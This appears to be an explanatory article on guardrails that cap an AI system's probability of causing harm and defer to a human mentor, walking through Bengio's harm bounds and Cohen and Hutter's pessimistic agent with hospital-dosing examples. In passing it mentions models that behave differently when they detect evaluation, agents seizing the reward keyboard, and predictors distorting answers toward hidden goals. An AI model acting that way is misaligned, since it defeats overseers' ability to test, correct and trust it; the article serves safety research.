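# AI systems that cap their own probability of causing harm and ask humans when unsure

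## The problem: acting safely when the risk itself is uncertain

An AI system can limit the harm it does by estimating, before each action, how likely that action is to cause damage. It refuses to act if a cautious estimate is too high, and asks a human to decide if it cannot determine the risk. Most formal designs for such systems date from 2020 or later and come from machine-learning theorists. The designs share a difficulty because the real probability of harm depends on how the world works, which neither the designers nor the system can establish for certain. A useful cap on risk therefore has to hold even where the hypotheses the system rates most probable are wrong. So far the researchers have produced mostly theorems, each valid under stated assumptions, and a few small experiments.

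### What testing before release can miss

Developers usually judge a model's safety by testing it before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand.

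Extrapolation helps to some extent. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even where none had appeared, and projected the highest of these probabilities to larger volumes. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test queries resemble those of real users, and often they don't. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of medical models that did well on benchmarks but still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Simulating real use before release narrows this gap. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models that use tools are the hardest to simulate, because the tester may have to reconstruct outside systems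 whose state keeps changing.

Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to a press notice from the office of the International AI Safety Report (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, raised the same worry two years earlier in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He called tests "spot checks" that can prove something is wrong but can't show that a system is safe. He thinks the law should require such tests, but that developers also need to check each answer or action in its own context while the system is running.

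Such a check is a guardrail. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Before each step, the guardrail receives the task, the history so far and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts: pass, hold or block. It looks for actions that are immediately hazardous and for those that seem harmless alone but complete a hazardous sequence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to work at this level: the set of all possible inputs is astronomically large, whereas the safety of one answer to one question is more likely to be a tractable problem.

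### Theories, harm and the choice to abstain

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to propose drug doses. Its designers most want to avoid a dangerous bleed within a day of the dose. This bleed is the harm event, written H, and it either happens or does not.

Whether H happens depends on facts about the patient that the system can't see directly. A theory is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the world produces observations, here the test results, the response to the drug and the bleed. (Other names for it are hypothesis and world-model.) The unknown theory that actually generates the data is the true theory. Before seeing any data, the system gives each theory a weight, the prior. After seeing data it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior:

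P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory gains weight if it made the observed data likely. The following table uses invented numbers for a case where a blood test has just come back normal.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a normal blood test | Posterior | Chance of a bleed from the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient clears the drug normally | 50% | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| The patient clears the drug slowly | 40% | 20% | 16% | 5% |
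| Another medicine blocks clearance | 10% | 20% | 4% | 60% |

Real systems would need far more than three theories. In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests setting the prior by writing theories as computer programs and giving a program of length L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler theories get a higher prior probability.

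The essay also explains why a system should keep many theories. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation that fits the data, even though others may fit equally well, so the model can be confidently wrong. More data of the same kind won't necessarily fix this. For example, if the sickest patients in a hospital's records always got the highest doses, the records fit both the theory that high doses kill patients and the theory that the illness does.

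A guardrail compares the calculated probability of H with a rejection threshold, C, and refuses the dose if the probability is higher. The system can then abstain, which means giving no answer or taking no action and falling back on a default, such as leaving the current treatment unchanged. But an untreated patient may also come to harm, so the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it.

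Alternatively, the system can ask a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that chooses the action in its place. In the hospital, this would be the doctor on duty. The mentor need not be the best doctor available, or good at spotting danger in other people's plans. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that a human overseer might fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet never take that sequence when choosing the actions personally.

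### An estimate of harm and a bound on harm

Medicine already has numerical caps on risk. Some early cancer trials, in which doctors raise the dose of a new drug step by step, use a method called escalation with overdose control. According to *GUIP1*, an article on software for planning such trials, the method picks each dose so that the posterior probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose stays within a preset limit. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung-cancer drug ceritinib that set this limit at 25%.

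This kind of probability is an average over theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the patient in the table, the average chance of a bleed is 0.80 × 1% + 0.16 × 5% + 0.04 × 60% = 4%. If C is 6%, the guardrail allows the dose. Before the blood test, the average was 8.5%, so the guardrail would have blocked it. The 4% figure is a fair summary of what the system knows, but if the patient is in fact taking a medicine that blocks clearance, the chance of a bleed is 60% and the guardrail still allows the dose.

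Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a committee. Its members hold different theories that fit the available data equally well, and one theory, nobody knows which, is correct. Each member estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Averaging their estimates amounts to a vote with equal weights, which works well as long as the majority sides with the member who is right. If that member is in the minority, the committee can approve a harmful action. Only the highest estimate is certain to be at least as high as the correct member's. A guaranteed upper limit on the risk therefore has to be the most worried member's estimate, even though that member is probably mistaken.

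Taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly everything, because a large enough set of theories always includes one that predicts disaster. Theories also differ in credibility, which the posterior measures. A workable rule therefore considers only theories with enough posterior weight and uses the highest probability of harm among them. Under suitable assumptions, this gives a harm bound, a computable number that the true probability of harm exceeds with probability at most δ, a small stated failure chance.

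For the patient in the table, the decision then depends on whether the theory with 4% of the weight counts as credible. If it does, the bound is 60% and the guardrail blocks the dose. If it doesn't, the bound falls to 5% and the patient gets the drug. A strict standard for ignoring theories increases safety, but it also means more doses are blocked, many of which would have done no harm.

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, as when patients are picked at random from a stable population. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory as records accumulate. If the patient population changes, or the system's own doses affect the data it receives next, the data are no longer i.i.d., and theorists have only weaker guarantees.

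### Why the system cannot simply learn from its mistakes

A system unsure of a dose could try it and see what happens. Much of learning theory relies on this kind of trial and error, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that it assumes no single mistake is too harmful. The usual measure of success is regret, the shortfall against some comparison policy, and the usual goal is for average regret per step to shrink to zero. A learner can meet that goal even after many serious errors. Plaut and colleagues instead score a system by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a single step where catastrophe is certain makes the whole score zero.

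Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, often avoid the problem by assuming that every situation can be reached from every other, so any mistake can be undone. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and considers agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure it hasn't missed something better. The paper proves that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

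The strong form of this theorem needs one assumption about the world, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The theorem also exposes an oddity in the standard definition of optimal behaviour, which compares an agent only with what it can still achieve from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would be better.

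In the hospital, a system that tried every dose to learn its effect would eventually give a lethal one. Cohen and colleagues proposed leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, and a lot of later work has done the same. The system learns about unfamiliar actions by watching the mentor choose among them. Safety then depends partly on the mentor, whose mistakes the system may learn.

### How the proposals developed

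In 2020, Cohen and Hutter described an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible theories and sometimes defers to a mentor. Cohen has since co-written several of the main papers in the field. One of them, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), describes a simpler successor that defers to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a fixed level.

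In a February 2024 essay, Bengio asked whether unlimited computing power would make a provably safe AI possible. He proposed that the AI reject any action for which some plausible theory predicts major harm. He hoped to approximate this rule with large neural networks, in a way that would give stronger assurance of safety as computing power increased.

Bengio and Cohen wrote the harm-bound paper with colleagues in August 2024, and it appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They proved theorems about the rule and tested it on a toy problem small enough for exact calculation. Their framework comes from a proposal by David Dalrymple and others for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. The harm bound could serve as the verifier.

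In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to build what he calls a Scientist AI. In June 2026 he and his colleagues published their safety argument, which addresses a different danger, that the predicting system might acquire goals of its own and distort its answers to serve them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument for a general audience. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

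Researchers now pursue five main approaches:

- A guardrail can judge each action by the most cautious theory that the data still leave plausible, as in the harm-bound paper.
- A pessimistic agent, of the kind that Cohen and Hutter designed, plans for the worst case among its leading theories and lets a mentor take over when the mentor might do better.
- Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without weights on theories, and have the system ask for help when a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already shown what to do.
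- The Scientist AI is a predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome, with a guardrail that uses its predictions to decide which answers to release.
- Where designers already have a reliable model of the environment they can compute the risk from it directly, and where they have suitable past cases they can use those to calibrate the point at which the system blocks an action, a method analysed by Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*.

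## Judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues describe a rule that a computer could follow. A guardrail judges each action beforehand by the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Their harm-bound paper proves one result for i.i.d. data and another for data that change as the system acts, with a different definition of "plausible" for each.

In his February 2024 essay, Bengio compares the search for such a theory to people thinking of a believable way a plan could end in disaster and hesitating.

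The theorems assume that the "oracle" in the paper's title supplies the exact posterior weight of every theory and each theory's probability of harm for any proposed action. Neural networks can at best approximate these numbers.

A second patient at the hospital shows how the rules differ. The dosing system started with equal weight on three theories, and several test results have since moved most of that weight to one. The numbers are again invented.

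| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of a bleed | Posterior × probability of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clearance of the drug | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Slow clearance | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0032 |
| Clearance blocked by another medicine | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The last column adds up to 0.016, the average probability of a bleed. If C is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the dose.

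### When the data come from a stable source

Proposition 3.1 in the paper covers i.i.d. data. It assumes that the theories form a finite or infinite list, that no two of them describe the same distribution, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior weight then tends to 1 as observations accumulate, so from some observation onwards it has the highest weight.

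Suppose the true theory gives each blood test a 10% chance of an abnormal result, and its only rival gives it 20%. By Bayes' rule, each abnormal result halves the ratio of the true theory's weight to the rival's, and each normal result multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If 10 of the first 100 tests are abnormal, the ratio grows about 39-fold. After another 100 tests with the same outcome, it has grown about 1,500-fold in total. An unusual number of abnormal results can lower the ratio for a while, but over a long series of tests the true theory gains.

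An endless list of rival theories needs a stronger argument, because there might always be one more that hasn't yet fallen behind. The argument uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 with only an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the missing steps. An endless record of i.i.d. observations would reveal the exact frequency of every outcome, and so identify the theory that produced it. The posterior therefore has to approach certainty as the record grows.

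The condition on the prior is needed because Doob's theorem guarantees convergence only for some set of theories whose total prior probability is 1. Critics have pointed out that someone could put the entire prior on one theory, satisfy the theorem, and still be wrong whenever another theory is true. But if the true theory has a prior above zero, it must belong to that set, so the posterior converges on it. This argument can fail for theories that vary continuously, such as every possible bleed rate between 0 and 1, because each single rate can have a prior of zero. Miller accepts that nobody can then say whether the posterior would converge on a particular rate.

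Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when the true theory has zero prior probability. The coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, a bias towards heads and an equally strong bias towards tails. The posterior switches between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

To get from convergence to a bound on harm, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that the theory gives the action. It then consults the theory with the largest product, here called the cautious theory. The bound is the cautious theory's probability of harm, without the weight. According to Proposition 3.3, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm once enough data have come in. The proof is short. With w for posterior weight and h for probability of harm, and with the true theory already in the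 lead:

w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true)

No theory has a larger weight than the true one, so w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(cautious) × h(cautious). The cautious theory has the largest product w × h, so w(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true). Together these give w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true), and dividing both sides by w(true) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true).

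For the patient in the table, the largest product is 0.012, which comes from the blocked-clearance theory. The guardrail therefore uses that theory's harm probability of 0.6 and blocks the dose, even though the theory has only 2% of the weight.

The theorem does not give the number of observations needed for the true theory to take the lead. That number depends on the theories, the prior and chance variation in the data, and nobody running the system could tell whether it had been reached. Once it has been reached, the guardrail no longer needs the caution, because the leading theory is the true one and its probability of harm is exactly right. Caution is useful earlier, while the leading theory may still be wrong, and the i.i.d. theorem gives no guarantee for that period. The paper calls the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and offers the result as a template for later variants.

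### A floor under the true theory's weight

Once the system's own doses influence the test results, each theory has to be a probability distribution over the whole sequence of observations, in which the next result can depend on all the earlier ones. The true theory must still have a prior probability above zero, but the list of theories may now contain duplicates.

Convergence is no longer certain. If two theories agree about every observation still to come, further data can't separate them.

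The authors therefore prove a weaker result, that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. They track the inverse of the weight, 1/w(true), which rises when the evidence goes against the true theory. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that if the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this inverse after the next observation is never higher than its current value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

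Suppose the true theory and one rival each have half the weight, so the inverse of the true theory's weight is 2. The true theory gives a normal test result a probability of 80%, and the rival gives it 50%. After a normal result, the true theory's weight rises to about 62% and the inverse falls to 1.625. After an abnormal result, its weight falls to about 29% and the inverse rises to 3.5. Normal results come up 80% of the time, so the expected inverse is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as before the test.

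The same happens with any numbers. By Bayes' rule,

new inverse = old inverse × (average probability of the observation over all theories ÷ the true theory's probability of it)

To find the expected value, one multiplies the ratio in brackets by the true theory's probability for each possible observation, and adds up the results. The true theory's probability cancels. What remains is the sum of the average probabilities of all the possible observations, which is 1. (The sum is less than 1 if some rival allows observations that the true theory rules out, and then the expected inverse falls.)

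Bengio and colleagues explain the consequence by treating the inverse as the price of a share. By the lemma, nobody could expect to make money by holding the share. If the price had a chance greater than δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell when the price got there, and expect a profit. That would contradict the lemma, so the chance is at most δ.

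The formal version of this argument is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, limits the chance that a non-negative quantity greatly exceeds its average at one moment. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as the extension of that limit to all moments at once. For the weights, it yields Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

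w(true) ≥ δ × prior(true) at every step

With a prior of 1/3 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 1/60, or about 1.7%. The bound holds at every step, which helps a guardrail that makes thousands of decisions. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the true theory's probability drops below the floor to 5% over the whole life of the system. Markov's inequality alone would allow a 5% chance at each new observation, and those chances could add up.

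In general, nobody can raise this floor. The paper proves this with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The true theory gives one signal a probability of δ, and the other gives it a probability of 1. If the signal appears, which happens with probability δ, the true theory's weight drops to about δ times its prior, assuming the prior was small. The theories agree about everything afterwards, so later observations don't change the weight.

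### From the floor to a weak bound

A bound on harm now follows in one line. The true theory's product of weight and harm can't exceed the largest product on the list. Dividing that product by the true theory's weight gives its probability of harm, and the weight is at least δ × prior(true). So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

h(true) ≤ largest product ÷ (δ × prior(true))

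This is Proposition 4.3, the weak bound. For the patient in the table, with δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012 ÷ (0.05 × 1/3) = 0.72, and the guardrail blocks the dose.

The weak bound also clears up a difficulty in Bengio's essay. He proposed searching for a theory with a high joint probability of being true and predicting harm, and rejecting the action if this probability exceeded a threshold. The joint probability is the product in the table's last column. Its highest value is 0.012, so a threshold of 0.05 would not reject the action. But a product can be small because the theory has little weight, and the true theory may have little weight too. A designer therefore has to divide by the lowest weight that the true theory is likely to reach, which raises 0.012 to 0.72, above the threshold.

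That division also makes the bound crude, because it inflates the predictions of well-supported theories along with the rest. The normal-clearance theory has 90% of the weight and puts the probability of a bleed at 0.001, yet it alone would push the bound to 0.054, enough to block the dose. The bound can even exceed 1, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. With δ = 0.01, the patient's bound is 3.6.

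### The plausibility cut-off and the strong bound

A better method uses the floor only to decide which theories to consult, and leaves their probabilities of harm unchanged. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and works down the list, keeping a running total of the weights. It consults a theory if that theory's weight is at least a fraction α (the plausibility cut-off) of the total so far, including its own weight.

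In the example, normal clearance comes first, so its fraction of the running total is 1. The fraction for slow clearance is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and for blocked clearance it is 0.02/1, or 0.02. With α = 0.05, the guardrail includes only normal and slow clearance, and the highest probability of harm is 0.04, so the dose passes at C = 0.05. With α = 0.01, it includes all three theories, and the highest probability is 0.6, so the dose fails at the same C.

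The number of theories to consult is finite, even if the list is endless. The tenth theory in the ranking can have at most a tenth of the running total, because each of the nine above it weighs at least as much. By the same reasoning, at most 1/α theories can qualify, or 20 for α = 0.05 and 100 for α = 0.01.

For the guarantee, α has to be smaller than δ × prior(true). The running total never exceeds 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α qualifies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never drops below δ × prior(true), which is more than α. The true theory is then among the consulted theories at every step (Proposition 4.4). The highest probability of harm in a group that includes the true theory can't be lower than the true theory's own, and this gives the paper's strongest result, Proposition 4.5. If α < δ × prior(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ,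 at every step and for every action,

h(true) ≤ highest h among the consulted theories

The cut-off comes from earlier work on imitation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator using theories of the demonstrator's behaviour. For each action, the system takes the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns, so it acts alone only when every plausible theory gives the demonstrator some chance of taking the same action. The paper proves that the true theory stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/prior(true). The harm bound uses the same set of theories but takes the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of an action.

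With a prior of 1/3, that formula gives 85% for α = 0.05 and 97% for α = 0.01. The next table compares all the rules on the same patient.

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at C = 0.05 | Guarantee that the true probability is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.016 | Allow | None |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.6 | Block | Only for i.i.d. data, after an unknown number of observations |
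| Weak bound, δ = 0.05 | 0.72 | Block | 95% |
| Strong bound, α = 0.05 | 0.04 | Allow | Up to about 85% |
| Strong bound, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | Block | Up to about 97% |

For the strong bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 1/60, or about 0.0167. Blocked clearance, at 0.02, still qualifies as a plausible theory, so the strong bound is 0.6. The weak bound is 0.72 at the same failure chance.

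### What the percentages mean and how to choose the cut-off

The 85% in the table means that, whichever theory is true, the test results have at most a 15% chance of ever making the guardrail drop that theory. It is not the probability that this particular patient's risk is below 4%. Judgments about this patient should use the posterior, which gives blocked clearance a probability of 2%.

Suppose the patient does take the other medicine. Then the true theory's weight has fallen from 1/3 to 0.02, or 6% of its prior. By Proposition 4.2, the chance that it would ever fall that far was at most 6%. In that unlikely case, the guardrail with α = 0.05 approves a dose that has a 60% chance of causing a bleed.

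More evidence can lower the bound without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the patient has another blood test. A normal result has an 80% chance under normal clearance and a 20% chance under each of the other two theories. If the result is normal, the posteriors become roughly 0.973, 0.022 and 0.005. Blocked clearance no longer qualifies at α = 0.01, so the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.04 and the guardrail allows the dose. The 97% guarantee still applies because it covered every future step from the start.

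With i.i.d. data, the true theory eventually holds more than 1 − α of the weight. No other theory then qualifies, so the guardrail uses the true probability of harm and the strong bound becomes exact. The true theory may never reach that weight with changing data.

Choosing α is easy in the example because every theory has a prior of 1/3. In practice, nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. In a toy example with about half a million theories, they set α at 10^(−14). If those theories had equal priors, the true one would start with about two millionths of the weight, and the chance of ever dropping it would be around five in a billion. A cut-off that low also keeps theories a trillion times less credible than the leading one,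 and any of them could block an action. In a toy experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a gambling game that ends if the machine explodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action.

### What the authors claim

Bengio and colleagues describe a guarantee for every context as a long-term goal. They don't claim to have a guardrail ready for use.

Bengio expects that neural networks could approximate the posterior ever more closely with more computation and no extra data, which supports the hope that safety will improve with computing power. This argument applies to the strong bound, which holds from the first observation, but not to the i.i.d. bound, which takes effect only after enough observations, however good the computation.

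All the bounds apply to the probability of harm that a theory assigns, so they are only as good as the theories' definitions of harm. Suppose H means a bleed in one theory and a recorded bleed in another. The two theories fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records.

The bounds also require the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts the theorems but argues that nobody can check this condition independently. Confirming that some theory on the list describes the world correctly wherever harm is at stake would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorem has no approximate version that applies if the condition fails.

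This is a fair description of the theorem, but designers don't have to check the list theory by theory. They can include every theory that a computer program can express, as Bengio suggested in his essay. The truth is then much more likely to be on the list, but its prior will be tiny, and α has to be even smaller than that prior. In their 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI, whose guardrail tests the rise in the log-odds of harm, Bengio and colleagues claim safety only relative to the posterior, and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

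The harm-bound paper ends with six open problems: limiting how much the guardrail overestimates harm, estimating the posterior efficiently, finding a cautious theory fast enough to check each action, deriving bounds from partial theories, turning a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability, and correcting for the errors of a neural network that only approximates the bound.

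The system may never correct its overestimates of harm. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a safe action. If the guardrail blocks the action because of that theory, the system never makes the observation that would refute it. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea they take from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

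## A pessimistic agent that hands decisions to a mentor

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 learns from rewards and chooses its own actions, while the guardrail in the harm-bound paper checks actions that another system proposes. The agent also needs no definition of harm, which the guardrail's designers have to supply beforehand. Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of any given kind, if a program with limited running time could recognise the event.

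### Planning for the worst case

The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A policy's value under a theory is the total reward the theory predicts for it, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent selects theories from most to least probable until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fixed share, β. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these theories predicts. It then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

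The share β works similarly to the plausibility cut-off α, but it sets how much of the total weight the agent must cover.

The second hospital patient again serves as an example, now with invented values for two policies.

| Theory | Posterior | Value of full doses | Value of half doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clearance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Slow clearance | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Blocked clearance | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

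With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the normal-clearance theory and gives full doses. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the slow-clearance theory. The lowest value across these two theories is 0.60 for full doses and 0.65 for half doses, so the agent gives half doses. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three theories and still gives half doses, because the lowest value is now 0.10 for full doses and 0.50 for half doses. An agent that averaged over the theories would give full doses, because the average value is 0.86 for full doses and 0.69 for half doses.

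### When the agent asks

Such an agent avoids experiments, so it might never find out that full doses are safe for this patient. The mentor fills the gap. The agent keeps a second list of theories, about how the mentor behaves, and updates their weights whenever the mentor chooses an action. At each step it draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of behaving like that mentor in that world. It queries the real mentor if

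sampled value > pessimistic value + noise

The pessimistic value is the highest worst-case value the agent can find, which is 0.50 in the example with β = 0.99. The noise is a fresh random number above zero, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent also asks the mentor whenever the pessimistic value is 0.

Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent already knows that the doctor gives full doses. If the agent draws normal clearance, the sampled value is 0.90, and it queries if the noise is below 0.40, which happens 20% of the time. If it draws slow clearance, the chance of a query is 5%, and if it draws blocked clearance, it doesn't query. The overall probability of a query is 0.90 × 20% + 0.08 × 5%, or 18.4%.

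### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true theory of the world and the true theory of the mentor, each with positive prior weight. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. They don't assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, or that the world stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the limit, with probability 1 (Corollary 6), and the probability of a query tends to zero (Corollary 7). The proof assumes, for contradiction, that following the mentor keeps looking better by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep querying with at least some fixed probability, and would learn from watching the mentor to predict accurately the next few steps under the mentor's policy. Any advantage within those steps would raise the pessimistic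 value, so the advantage must lie further ahead. Repeating the argument moves the advantage further into the future until discounting makes it smaller than the margin, which contradicts the assumption.

Like the standard definition of optimal behaviour, Corollary 6 compares policies only from the agent's current position, so irreversible damage the agent has already done doesn't count against it. Neither corollary gives a rate, so the agent could query at almost every step for a century without violating either one. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in worlds this general, and traps make regret bounds impossible.

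### Respecting precedent

The safety result, Theorem 11, concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history so far and the next action, within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either an action chosen by the mentor does so, or E never happens. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true theory, μ, and c_E is a number that depends on the event.

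The proof constructs a twin of the true theory that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The twin's program needs only an extra check for E, so it is also on the agent's list. Its prior weight divided by that of the true theory is c_E. Because the two theories predict the same observations until E happens, no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. The supermartingale argument in the previous section shows that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the twin's weight is unlikely to fall far either.

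The theories the agent discards weigh less than 1 − β in total, so it keeps any twin that weighs more than 1 − β. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers any other plan with a value above 0, and if there is none, it has to ask the mentor.

The bound requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ) = 0.01, c_E = 0.001 and the failure chance is 1%, then 1 − β must be 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^(−7), so β must be 0.9999999. At β = 0.99999, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding failure is 0, so it guarantees nothing.

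These numbers are generous. If each extra bit of program halves the prior, c_E = 0.001 leaves about ten bits to describe the event. For an event that takes 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be around 10^(−34). Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, so that the true theory gains weight before the agent takes over. That raises w(μ) but doesn't change c_E, because the twin gains weight at the same rate.

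In return, the designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. The theorem covers disasters that nobody would recognise until much later. It applies equally to unprecedented cures, a drawback discussed in a later section. It covers only first occurrences, so it doesn't stop the agent from repeating a mistake the mentor once made.

It follows that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes less likely to take any action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions. Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism discourages tampering with the reward. Suppose the operators type the reward on a keyboard. One theory equates reward with whatever someone types, and another with the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would bring high reward only under the first theory, so a pessimistic agent that considers both theories plausible would judge the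 seizure by the second and expect little reward from it. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

### More than a copy of the mentor

Even with β close to 1, an agent can remain distinguishable from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove this using a mentor who flips a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75. By Corollary 6, the agent's value must reach at least that in the limit. If the agent played tails and then alternated heads and tails, its value would be 0.737 at a discount factor of 0.9, because the smaller reward comes first. After playing tails, it therefore has to play more heads than tails within a limited number of steps. By Theorem 15, the long-run share of heads stays above one half for any β.

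An outside observer who tests the flips for bias will therefore become 99% sure that the coin is not fair, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Theorem 11 implies that if β is high enough for the theorem to cover the observer's verdict, the mentor probably makes the flip that brings the observer to 99%. The agent can therefore bring a situation close to a change that an ordinary choice by the mentor then completes.

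The reason to prefer this agent to an imitator is that it could outperform the mentor, but the argument that it would is informal outside toy cases. Cohen and Hutter think people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

### Imitation with queries

In their 2021 paper on imitation, Cohen and colleagues applied the same pessimism to an agent that has no reward. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns to it. Where the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent queries the human demonstrator.

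In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and sends restaurant preferences to a booking team. Each of three clients has a hidden pattern of tastes on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the client's own. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible theories gave a certain recommendation for the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11, so it made the recommendation on its own half as often as the demonstrator would have. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

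Theorem 1 in the paper limits the queries in general. If one cubes the query probability at every step and adds up the results for ever, the expected total is at most

number of actions × (24 ÷ prior of the true theory + 12) ÷ α³

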